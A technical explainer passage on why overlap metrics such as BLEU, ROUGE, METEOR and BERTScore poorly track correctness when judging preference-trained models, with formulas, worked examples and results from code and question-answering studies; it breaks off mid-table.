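# Why reference-overlap metrics mislead about gains from preference training

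## What are overlap scores, and what is preference training?

An overlap score measures how similar one text is to another. In tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the other text is usually a reference solution, which is the worked answer that comes with a test question. The best-known overlap scores are BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. Preference training tunes a language model on judgements about which outputs are better. Some research papers report that a model's outputs score closer to the reference solutions after preference training, and conclude that the model now reasons better.

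For example, in *Enhancing LLMs for Physics Problem-Solving using Reinforcement Learning with Human-AI Feedback*, Anand, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tuned several small models on Indian high-school physics questions. Their abstract reports "marked improvements in reasoning and accuracy" for the best model, based on a METEOR score of 58.67 and a separate "Reasoning score" of 0.74. METEOR comes from machine translation research and compares words. How far it can be used to judge physics answers depends on what the score is calculated from.

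### Scores that count shared words

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "The net force is zero" contains five 1-grams and four 2-grams, the first of which is "the net". Most overlap scores start by counting the n-grams that an output shares with the reference solution. They then divide this count by the number of n-grams in the output, which gives precision, or by the number in the reference, which gives recall.

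BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, is a precision score. For each length n from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(C_{\text{out}}(g),\,C_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}C_{\text{out}}(g)}$$

Here g runs over the distinct n-grams in the output, and C counts how often g occurs in each text. The minimum in the numerator "clips" the count, so that repetition earns nothing. If the output is "force force force force" and the reference contains "force" once, the 1-gram precision is 1/4. The four precisions then go into a geometric mean, which a brevity penalty (BP) scales down if the output is short:

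$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a two-word output could reach full precision by using a safe phrase. The penalty leaves an output half as long as the reference with about 37% of its score. A high BLEU score therefore means that most of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and that the output is not much shorter than the reference.

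Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. A single sentence can easily share no 4-gram with its reference, and Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warned in *METEOR* that sentence-level BLEU scores can be meaningless for this reason. Software often smooths the counts to avoid this, as Chang, Kim and colleagues did in *BLEUBERI* (2025).

ROUGE turns the division round. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined ROUGE-N as n-gram recall:

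$$\text{ROUGE-}N=\frac{\sum_{g\in\text{ref}}C_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g\in\text{ref}}C_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

A high value means that the output contains most of the reference's n-grams. Extra text does not lower the value, because the formula's denominator depends only on the reference's length.

ROUGE-L drops fixed n-grams and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words,

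$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

where β sets the weight of recall against precision. Lin's own example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 is the same for both. ROUGE-L with β = 1 gives them 0.75 and 0.5. The order of the words now makes a difference, though a sentence that reverses who shot whom still gets half marks. A high ROUGE-L means that much of the reference's wording reappears in the reference's order.

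METEOR is more forgiving about individual words. It aligns the output with the reference word by word, first pairing identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. If m words find a partner, precision P is m divided by the length of the output and recall R is m divided by the length of the reference. The score combines them with a penalty for scattered matches:

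$$F_{\text{mean}}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P},\qquad \text{Penalty}=0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^{3},\qquad \text{METEOR}=F_{\text{mean}}(1-\text{Penalty})$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie give the example of the output "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six output words match, in two chunks, so P is 1, R is 6/7, the penalty is about 0.02 and the METEOR score is roughly 0.85. Because METEOR weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, a high score mostly means that the output contains the reference's words and, to a smaller degree, that it keeps their order.

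Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced the constants in these formulas with three adjustable parameters, which they tuned against human ratings of translations. With the values they found best for adequacy and fluency together, the president sentence scores about 0.78 instead of about 0.85. METEOR scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

One overlap score for program code is CodeBLEU (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a weighted sum of four parts: ordinary BLEU, a BLEU that gives extra weight to programming keywords, the share of the reference's syntax subtrees found in the output, and the share of the reference's data-flow links (records of which variable gets its value from which) found in the output. A high CodeBLEU means that the output resembles the reference in text and structure, and computing it does not involve running either program.

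### Scores that compare embeddings

Counting words fails on paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, took the reference "people like foreign cars" and found that BLEU and METEOR both rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their remedy was to compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a token in its context. Tokens that the model treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar:

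$$\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\frac{\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}$$

To compute BERTScore, one takes each token of the reference, finds the output token with the highest cosine to it, and averages those maxima. That is recall. Doing the same from the output's side gives precision. With reference tokens x and output tokens y,

$$R=\frac1{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf y_j),\qquad P=\frac1{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf y_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

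BERTScore matches tokens "greedily", pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text, even if several tokens share the same match. A high score means that nearly every token in each text has a close match in the other.

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed that real BERTScores fall in a much narrower band. They therefore offered a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. If b were 0.7, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.5. Rescaling changes how impressive a score looks but not how systems rank. A raw BERTScore of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the content agrees. CodeBERTScore uses the same calculation with embeddings from CodeBERT, a model of program code, and leaves out tokens such as punctuation.

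A simpler method gives each text a single vector and takes the cosine between the two. The formula is the one above, with u representing the entire output and v the entire reference solution. A high value suggests that the embedding model places the two texts close together, often because they share subject matter. Since one vector represents a whole page of algebra, a single sign or digit can have very little effect on the result.

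### What BLEU and ROUGE were for

BLEU and ROUGE gave researchers a quick way to compare translation and summarisation systems by averaging scores over many texts. Lin cites an estimate that even a simple human evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests, would take more than 3,000 hours. The metrics worked well for ranking whole systems. On one DUC task in 2002, with 14 systems and 295 judged summaries from each, the systems' average ROUGE-2 scores correlated with human scores at 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the judges were rating how much of a human-written summary each system's summary covered, so their scores also measured a kind of similarity to a reference. Banerjee and Lavie found a correlation of 0.964 between METEOR and human ratings when they compared seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, but only 0.331 when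 they compared individual translations from the same data. Neither translation nor summarisation researchers were asking whether a particular text had reached the right final answer.

### How preference training works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. It begins with supervised tuning: developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers, so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like them. The result is the starting model for what follows. (Papers call it the "reference policy", which has nothing to do with the reference solution.)

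Next, the starting model or several models produce two or more outputs for the same prompt, and people or another AI system judge which is better. For example, Anand and colleagues collected six answers to each of 8,100 physics questions, including the reference solution. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rank the answers by quality of reasoning, with human validation, and took three pairs of a better and a worse answer from each ranking.

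One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, a second network that outputs a number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a judge prefers one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the language model in small steps so as to raise

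$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving the tuned model π away from the starting model π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without a limit the tuned model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

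Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to the PPO objective ties the reward to the ratio between the tuned and the starting model's probabilities. That ratio can take the reward's place in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the pairs alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

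Each update raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected response's, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

These formulas have no term for correctness, so preference training can teach it only through the choice of winners and losers. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), a physics study, pairs solutions checked for physical correctness with versions that contain deliberate errors in the execution of the steps, so training targets mistakes in carrying out the physics. If the winners are instead only fuller or better laid out, the model will learn length or layout just as readily.

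Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, works from scores instead of pairs. PPO normally needs an extra network, the value model, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO, as *BFS-PO* (2026) explains, replaces that costly network with a comparison inside a group. The model writes G outputs for one prompt, each gets a reward R, and the advantage of output i is

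$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times, and one attempt gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, so training makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. The objective in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also caps the size of each step, as PPO does, and keeps the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

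GRPO works with any numerical reward. If a reward model supplies the number, GRPO is preference training, like PPO. The number can also come from a verifier, a program that checks the answer or runs the code. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) credits such "verifiable rewards" with taking language models from pattern matching to multi-step reasoning. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward. It is also common to combine several rewards. In a mathematics example from *AlignTune* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of training, a correct final answer has a weight of 1.0, the presence of step-by-step reasoning has a weight of 0.5 whether or not the steps are correct, and a missing answer box is penalized.

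### Likeness, correctness and valid reasoning

Likeness to a reference is how closely one text resembles another. Correctness is whether the final answer is right, or whether the program does what the instruction asked. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, treats both test cases and reference programs as practical stand-ins for what the instruction asked, since an instruction in ordinary language is never a complete specification. Tests are probably the more thorough stand-in, though a test suite can have gaps. Reasoning is valid if each step follows from what came before, whether or not the final answer is right.

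An answer can easily be correct without resembling the reference, or the reverse. Someone who uses conservation of energy to find the speed of a sliding block may get the same number as a reference solution that uses Newton's second law, yet share few sentences with it. Copying the reference and changing one digit of the result makes the answer wrong but leaves nearly every n-gram unchanged.

A model can also reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, as an example from Anand and colleagues shows. The question gives a particle's position as 8t² **i** + 3 **j** − 17t² **k** and asks for the acceleration. Differentiating twice gives 16 **i** − 34 **k**. Their PPO-tuned model gave this answer, and they marked it correct. But the model justified it with a garbled appeal to the chain rule and never differentiated the position twice. An answer checker would miss this flaw, which a physics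 teacher reading the working would catch.

Training can affect a model's final answers and its reasoning steps differently. In *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), a round of GRPO raised accuracy on the logic test LogiQA by 7.51%, but the model's reasoning became terser and sometimes skipped intermediate steps. A skipped step may still be valid, but a reader can't check it. *Reason, Reward, Refine* measures the two separately by first matching the final answer and then having four human evaluators with strong entrance-exam scores locate errors in the steps.

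A score described as measuring reasoning may still partly measure similarity to a reference. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports answer accuracy alongside several other scores, one of which uses a language model to test whether the generated reasoning logically entails the reference explanation. This test is stricter than counting shared words, but it still uses one particular explanation as the standard, so a sound derivation that reasons differently could fail it.

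## How can a wrong solution score higher than a right one?

A wrong solution can outscore a right one if it keeps the reference's wording and changes only the part that makes it correct. For example, a physics question might be how far a car travels if it accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for 4 s. The answer is ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 metres.

Suppose the reference solution, lower-cased and 18 tokens long, is "the distance is half the acceleration times the time squared , so the distance is 24 metres ." The wrong candidate is the same text with 48 in place of 24, the result of forgetting to halve. The right candidate, 16 tokens long, uses a different method: "average speed is 6 m/s , and over 4 s the car covers 24 metres ." The average is 6 m/s because the car's speed rises steadily from 0 to 12 m/s.

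### Counting the matches

In the wrong candidate, 17 of the 18 tokens match the reference. The exception is "48", so two 2-grams, three 3-grams and three 4-grams that contain it don't match either. The right candidate shares only six tokens with the reference: "is", the comma, "the", "24", "metres" and the full stop. Its longest shared run is "24 metres ."

| | Wrong candidate (48 metres) | Right candidate (24 metres) |
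|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 17/18 | 6/16 |
| 2-gram precision | 15/17 | 2/15 |
| 3-gram precision | 13/16 | 1/14 |
| 4-gram precision | 12/15 | 0/13 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| METEOR (2005 version) | 0.94 | 0.29 |

Smoothing removes the zero, but the wrong candidate still scores higher. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the 2-, 3- and 4-gram fractions gives a BLEU score of 0.87 for the wrong candidate and 0.14 for the right one.

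Overlap scores do depend on the number. A copy of the reference with 24 left in place would score 1.00, so among answers with identical wording the right one scores highest. But the wrong number lowers the first candidate's score very little, while the different method takes away nearly all of the second candidate's score. In the 1-gram count, the right candidate's match on "24" counts as much as its match on the comma.

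### What a single token is worth

Other small edits to the reference solution show how loosely the cost of a change is tied to its importance:

| Edit to the reference | Still correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24" becomes "48" | no | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| "metres" becomes "kilometres" | no | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| "is 24" becomes "is not 24" | no | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "half" becomes "½" | yes | 0.84 | 0.94 |

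The harmless edit gets the lowest BLEU score in the table. Replacing "half" breaks four 4-grams because the word is in the middle of a long matching stretch, while changing the unit breaks only two because it is next to the final full stop. A minus sign in front of 24 would give the same figures as "not" if it counts as a separate token. The negated sentence has perfect ROUGE-1 recall because it contains every word of the reference. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) makes the same point about summaries, where a few added negations reverse the meaning but leave BLEU and ROUGE high.

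This problem gets worse as solutions get longer, because a single wrong token lowers the score less. A 200-token derivation that matches the reference except for one wrong digit in the middle still scores about 0.99 on BLEU-4 and 0.995 on ROUGE-L.

Reference-overlap metrics count every occurrence of a token about equally, so common words carry most of the total weight. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested this on COCO, a set of photographs with several human captions each. The experiment treated one set of captions as a system's output, damaged it, and scored it against the other captions. Removing the word "a" cut BLEU by 53.8%, METEOR by 17.9% and BERTScore by 12.9%. Removing "people" lowered the scores less because the word occurs less often, even though its loss does far more harm to a caption's meaning.

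One could give rare tokens more weight. BERTScore has an option that weights each token by the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. Zhang and colleagues found that this clearly helped with image captions, but in translation it sometimes helped slightly and sometimes not at all. In worked solutions, it would probably raise the weight of an unusual number such as 24 but lower the weight of "not" and the minus sign, which are common.

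### What a second reference repairs

Test designers can also supply several reference solutions. BLEU then counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them, while ROUGE and BERTScore usually take the best score against a single reference. Suppose the car question has a second reference, "the average speed is 6 m/s , so in 4 s the car covers 24 metres ."

With the second reference added, the right candidate matches 14 of its 16 tokens and 8 of its 13 4-grams. Its BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.70 and its ROUGE-L from 0.35 to 0.85, but the wrong candidate still scores higher, with 0.86 and 0.94. To outscore it, the right candidate would have to follow the second reference more closely. Extra references reduce the penalty for using a different method only if someone anticipated that method. They don't lower the score of a near-copy with the wrong number, and each new reference is another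 text that a wrong answer can resemble.

### What embeddings repair

Embeddings handle synonyms and paraphrase better than overlap metrics do. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* reports how closely three metrics match human similarity ratings of sentence pairs in the STS-B benchmark. The correlation is 0.31 for BLEU, 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.92 for a scorer built on the language model RoBERTa.

Embeddings also depend on context, so they reflect some changes in word order. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527 and BERTScore 0.685.

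Numbers are harder for BERTScore to distinguish, because 24 and 48 occur in similar contexts and so probably have similar vectors. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.9 and every other token in the wrong candidate matches perfectly. BERTScore recall is then (17 + 0.9)/18, or 0.994. The right candidate could beat that only if its tokens matched the reference's almost perfectly on average, which is rare when it uses a different method.

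*FinNuE* (2025), a study of financial text, traces the problem to two steps in the calculation. First, language models often split a number such as "3.56" into separate digits instead of treating it as a single quantity. Greedy matching then pairs the 4 in "revenue increased by 4%" with the 40 in "revenue increased by 40%" because the tokens are similar. The sentence score stays high despite the tenfold difference.

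Experiments on translations show the same problem. *DEMETR* (2022) damaged translations in controlled ways and measured how strongly each metric reacted. BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the sentence into lower case, which changes nothing important. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) notes that BERTScore's sensitivity to negation, 0.21, was the best that DEMETR found for any metric, but this is still lower than its sensitivity to lower-casing.

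An error can raise the score. In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. The example comes from a search for substitutions that the metric fails to penalize, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Scores that use one vector for a whole text have the same weakness. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% or 5%. The right answer was closer to the question in only 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50%. This test is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because the model must also encode that 20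 is more than 15, but it still shows that the vectors hold little information about a number's size.

A wrong solution can score higher partly because of how this field defines similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic, without accounting for negation, although researchers now use embedding similarity to judge whether answers are correct. Under the usual definition, "the distance is 24 metres" and "the distance is not 24 metres" match well.

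Training can help a metric detect a specific type of error it previously missed. *This is not correct!* presents NegBLEURT, a negation-aware version of the learned metric BLEURT. NegBLEURT beat every other metric on negations and antonyms and was no worse than BLEURT on other errors. Errors in digits, signs and units would presumably each need similar training.

### Why embedding scores crowd near the top

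With some embedding models, almost any two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so a score that high doesn't mean the texts are nearly identical. This happens because the model's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, a property researchers call anisotropy.

Suppose every text's vector has the value 10 in one coordinate, and the other coordinates hold a part specific to that text, with length 1. Two texts have a cosine of 1 if their specific parts are identical, 100/101 (about 0.99) if those parts are perpendicular, meaning they have nothing in common, and 99/101 (about 0.98) if they point in opposite directions. The cosine therefore stays between about 0.98 and 1 however much the specific parts differ.

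Real models come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into each coordinate's contribution and found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate it. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens.

The effect varies greatly between models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine between randomly paired texts for 19 models. It was 0.996 for GPT-2, 0.954 for RoBERTa-base and 0.696 for E5-large, but only 0.016 for all-mpnet-base. All-mpnet-base had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related sentences together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart. E5-large had it too, but its average is still high, so one has to measure this floor for each model.

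Dominant directions make cosine's rankings somewhat less accurate. A high floor alone need not do so, since the differences above it may still be informative. On the nine models in which a few directions held most of the variation, Parupudi found that cosine's average rank correlation with the datasets' labels was 0.324, and that removing the ten strongest directions raised it to 0.417.

### What a cosine above 99% shows

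*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026) reported an extreme gap between the two families of scores. Four models answered 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, and each reference was a machine-written summary of the human replies. The models' average cosine similarity to the references ranged from 99.10% to 99.51%, while BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches, ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. The study concluded that the models preserve the references' meaning but paraphrase heavily.

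The paper's own examples show that an answer can have a high cosine similarity to its reference without matching it in content. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a lost TV remote, while the model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The cosine similarity was 99.52%, above that model's average. Another answer was just a list of office words ("hello, thanks, please" and so on), while its reference described the replies in full sentences. Their similarity was 97.95%. A separate model that tests whether one text follows from another classed 86% to 90% of answer–reference pairs as neutral, meaning that the answer neither followed from the reference nor contradicted it.

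The low BLEU-1 figures are also probably due in large part to the brevity penalty, because the prompt limited answers to 50 words and the summaries were often much longer. ROUGE-1, which has no such penalty, was between 9% and 20%.

The February study had no baseline of unrelated texts. Several of the same researchers added one in June in *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026). They scored five models on 11,528 questions from the same forum and month, this time against the individual human replies. For the baseline, they gave each question the answer to a different question and scored everything again.

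| Score (%) | Real answers | Answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine (all-mpnet-base) | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3–86.6 | 84.3 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 |
| BLEU-1 | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |

A raw BERTScore of 86% is thus only about two points above the score of an answer to the wrong question. BLEU-1 has a high floor here for a different reason. It takes the best match among many replies (14 for the median question), and at least one of them will share a few words with almost any answer.

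Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B with the same answer prompt, but its cosine similarity to the reference text was 99.47% in February and 29.20% in June. The score fell because the measurement changed, not because the model got worse. The February study averaged RoBERTa-large's token vectors and compared the answer with a summary. The June study used an embedding model with contrastive training, compared the answer with each reply separately, and averaged the scores. Even against the best-matching reply, Llama's June score was only 58%.

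RECOM did not run RoBERTa-large in this way on random pairs, so it gives no direct floor for the 99%. The nearest measurement is Parupudi's 0.954 for the smaller RoBERTa-base. That score and the word list's 97.95% suggest that most of the 99% is floor, and that the rest reflects subject matter and style at least as much as meaning.

Contrastive cosine helps tell whether an answer belongs to its question. In RECOM, the scores of real and mismatched answers differed by about two standard deviations. But Krishnappa and colleagues point out that scoring above mismatched answers does not show that an answer is good, and they could not test for correctness because their questions asked for opinions. Both candidate solutions to the car problem would score above mismatched answers, since both are about a car's distance.

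The largest difference between any two of the five models on the same cosine similarity was under 0.1 standard deviations. On BERTScore precision, the models differed by up to 0.63 standard deviations, but their ranking almost exactly matched their order from shortest to longest answers. After a statistical correction for length, the largest difference fell to 0.09. The models may have been about equally good, as three LLM judges also found little difference between them. If so, the medium-sized difference in BERTScore precision mainly reflected the length of the answers rather than their quality.

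## How well do overlap scores track correct answers and working code?

Overlap scores track correctness weakly for individual programs and answers. They often track it better when averaged for each system, if the systems differ greatly in quality. Code gives the clearest evidence, because a test suite checks what a program does without comparing its text to a reference solution.

### Early validation on code

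Ren and colleagues first evaluated CodeBLEU in 2020, using human ratings rather than tests. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated programs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The programs came from three tasks: writing Java functions from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions. CodeBLEU correlated with the average ratings at 0.97 to 0.98, and ordinary BLEU at 0.92 to 0.97.

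These correlations rest on very few points. Each one compares system averages, with four systems in the first two tasks and only three in bug fixing. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and CodeBLEU's was 0.979. In the translation task, human programmers counted as one of the four systems.

High BLEU scores also went with poor ratings in the bug-fixing task, where the three systems averaged between 90 and 93 out of 100 on BLEU but only 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5 in the ratings. The bugs were small, so a faulty function looked much like its corrected version, and a system could score about 90 while leaving the bug in place. Ren and colleagues give a similar example, in which a function returns the wrong variable but still gets a BLEU score of 95 and a perfect match on syntax.

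Three years later, *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) measured how well each score's ranking of programs agreed with test results. OpenAI's Codex model had written the programs, in four programming languages, for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with test cases. The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

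| Score | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

According to the abstract, CodeBERTScore correlated with correctness better than all existing metrics did. But in the table it is about level with METEOR, which is slightly ahead in Java and, before rounding, in JavaScript. Embeddings from a model trained on code therefore offered little improvement over METEOR, a word-matching score designed for translation. CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax trees and data flow, did worse than METEOR in every language.

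Embeddings can still help in particular cases. In one example, the reference program finds the position of an object in a list. One candidate copies the reference's loop but only reports whether the object is in the list. Another uses a different kind of loop and finds the position correctly. BLEU is higher for the first candidate, while CodeBERTScore is higher for the correct one.

### Ten models and their test results

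Naik repeated the comparison in 2024 with ten models, including GPT-4, and found a much weaker relationship. The models wrote about 4,200 programs for HumanEval and for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Across these programs, passing all the tests had a correlation of 0.16 with CodeBERTScore and 0.10 with BERTScore. CodeBERTScore therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether programs pass. Its correlation is highly statistically significant because there are so many programs, but this only shows that the correlation is not zero.

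The tests are imperfect too. MBPP averages only three per problem, so some of the programs that passed were probably wrong. Such errors would weaken the correlation somewhat, but they seem unlikely to reduce a strong one to 0.16.

CodeBERTScore tracked editing effort much better, with a τ of 0.72. Naik measured this effort as the number of single-character changes needed to turn a program into the reference. The score could therefore be useful to programmers, since a program that fails its tests may still save time if it needs only a small correction. But closeness to the reference is a poor guide to whether a program already works, as the editing measure correlated with passing at only 0.19.

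Some of the models' averages show how far similarity and correctness can separate:

| Benchmark | Model | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore | CodeBLEU | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | WizardCoder-13B | 0.861 | 0.752 | 0.043 | 1.2% |
| MBPP | CodeGemma-7B | 0.861 | 0.749 | 0.241 | 49.4% |
| HumanEval | CodeLLaMA-13B | 0.835 | 0.705 | 0.063 | 1.8% |
| HumanEval | StarChat2-15B | 0.570 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 36.6% |

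WizardCoder and CodeGemma have the same BERTScore on MBPP, yet CodeGemma solves about forty times as many problems. The precision and recall behind their CodeBERTScores suggest why. WizardCoder had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.71, which is consistent with short or unfinished programs. Each token in a fragment can closely match one in the reference, even though the fragment can't pass a test. CodeGemma had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.79, which suggests working code with extra text around it. Averaging precision and recall hides whether a program is missing code or has extra text.

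On HumanEval, both embedding scores rank the two models in the wrong order. StarChat2's averages are so far below every other model's that some of its outputs may have been empty or badly formatted. CodeBLEU ranks both pairs correctly, so an older score can get a comparison right when a newer one gets it wrong.

### Translating machine code

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested decompilation, which turns machine code back into a higher-level language. Small differences in text matter a great deal in this task. The researchers generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum from its intermediate values, and compiled them with and without optimization. Meta's LLM Compiler model then decompiled the results. The researchers recompiled its output, ran it, and checked whether the checksum had stayed the same. They also calculated BLEU between the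 original and recompiled programs in assembly, the readable form of machine code.

| | Without optimization | With optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of outputs that compiled | 338 of 566 | 643 of 919 |
| Average BLEU-4, correct outputs | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Average BLEU-4, incorrect outputs | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of BLEU-4 with correctness | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of CodeBLEU with correctness | −0.05 | 0.35 |

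Outputs with a BLEU score above 0.9 frequently failed the checksum, and outputs below 0.7 often passed it. A compiler may rewrite a correct program into a shorter equivalent, which lowers BLEU. A decompiler may mistake an instruction that calculates a memory address for one that reads the memory at that address. This breaks the program but changes very little text, so BLEU stays high.

BLEU might look somewhat better if the study had been able to score every output. The comparison leaves out code that doesn't compile, because it can't go through the second half of the process, and those failures may have been easier to detect. The study also used random programs, which differ from those that people write. Within these limits, the highest correlation was 0.35, for the score that takes program structure into account.

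### Free-form answers

Ordinary questions have no test suite, so people or an LLM judge (a language model asked to grade outputs) must assess the answers. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) used human labels for 9,000 answers from five question-answering systems in a 2020 competition. ROUGE-L correlated with correctness at 0.35, METEOR at 0.34, BERTScore at 0.12 and BLEU at 0.11. Correlations were much higher on a task in which systems turned tables of facts into sentences, where ROUGE-L and BERTScore both reached 0.61 with a single reference. Scialom and Hill suggest that answers to questions are harder to score because several may be right and recognizing them can take general knowledge.

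In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CAP-Correctness to test this in more detail. It sorts answers into eight classes. Exact matches, paraphrases and different but valid answers share the top rank, followed by correct answers with true additions, partial answers, correct answers with false additions, wrong answers, and answers that contradict the reference or the question. The researchers took pairs of answers from different ranks among 7,827 test items and counted how often each score was higher for the better answer. The table also shows some of the harder comparisons.

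| Score | All ranks | Paraphrase above partial answer | Valid alternative above wrong answer | True additions above false additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 34.8% |
| METEOR | 53.7% | 41.3% | 39.9% | 36.4% |
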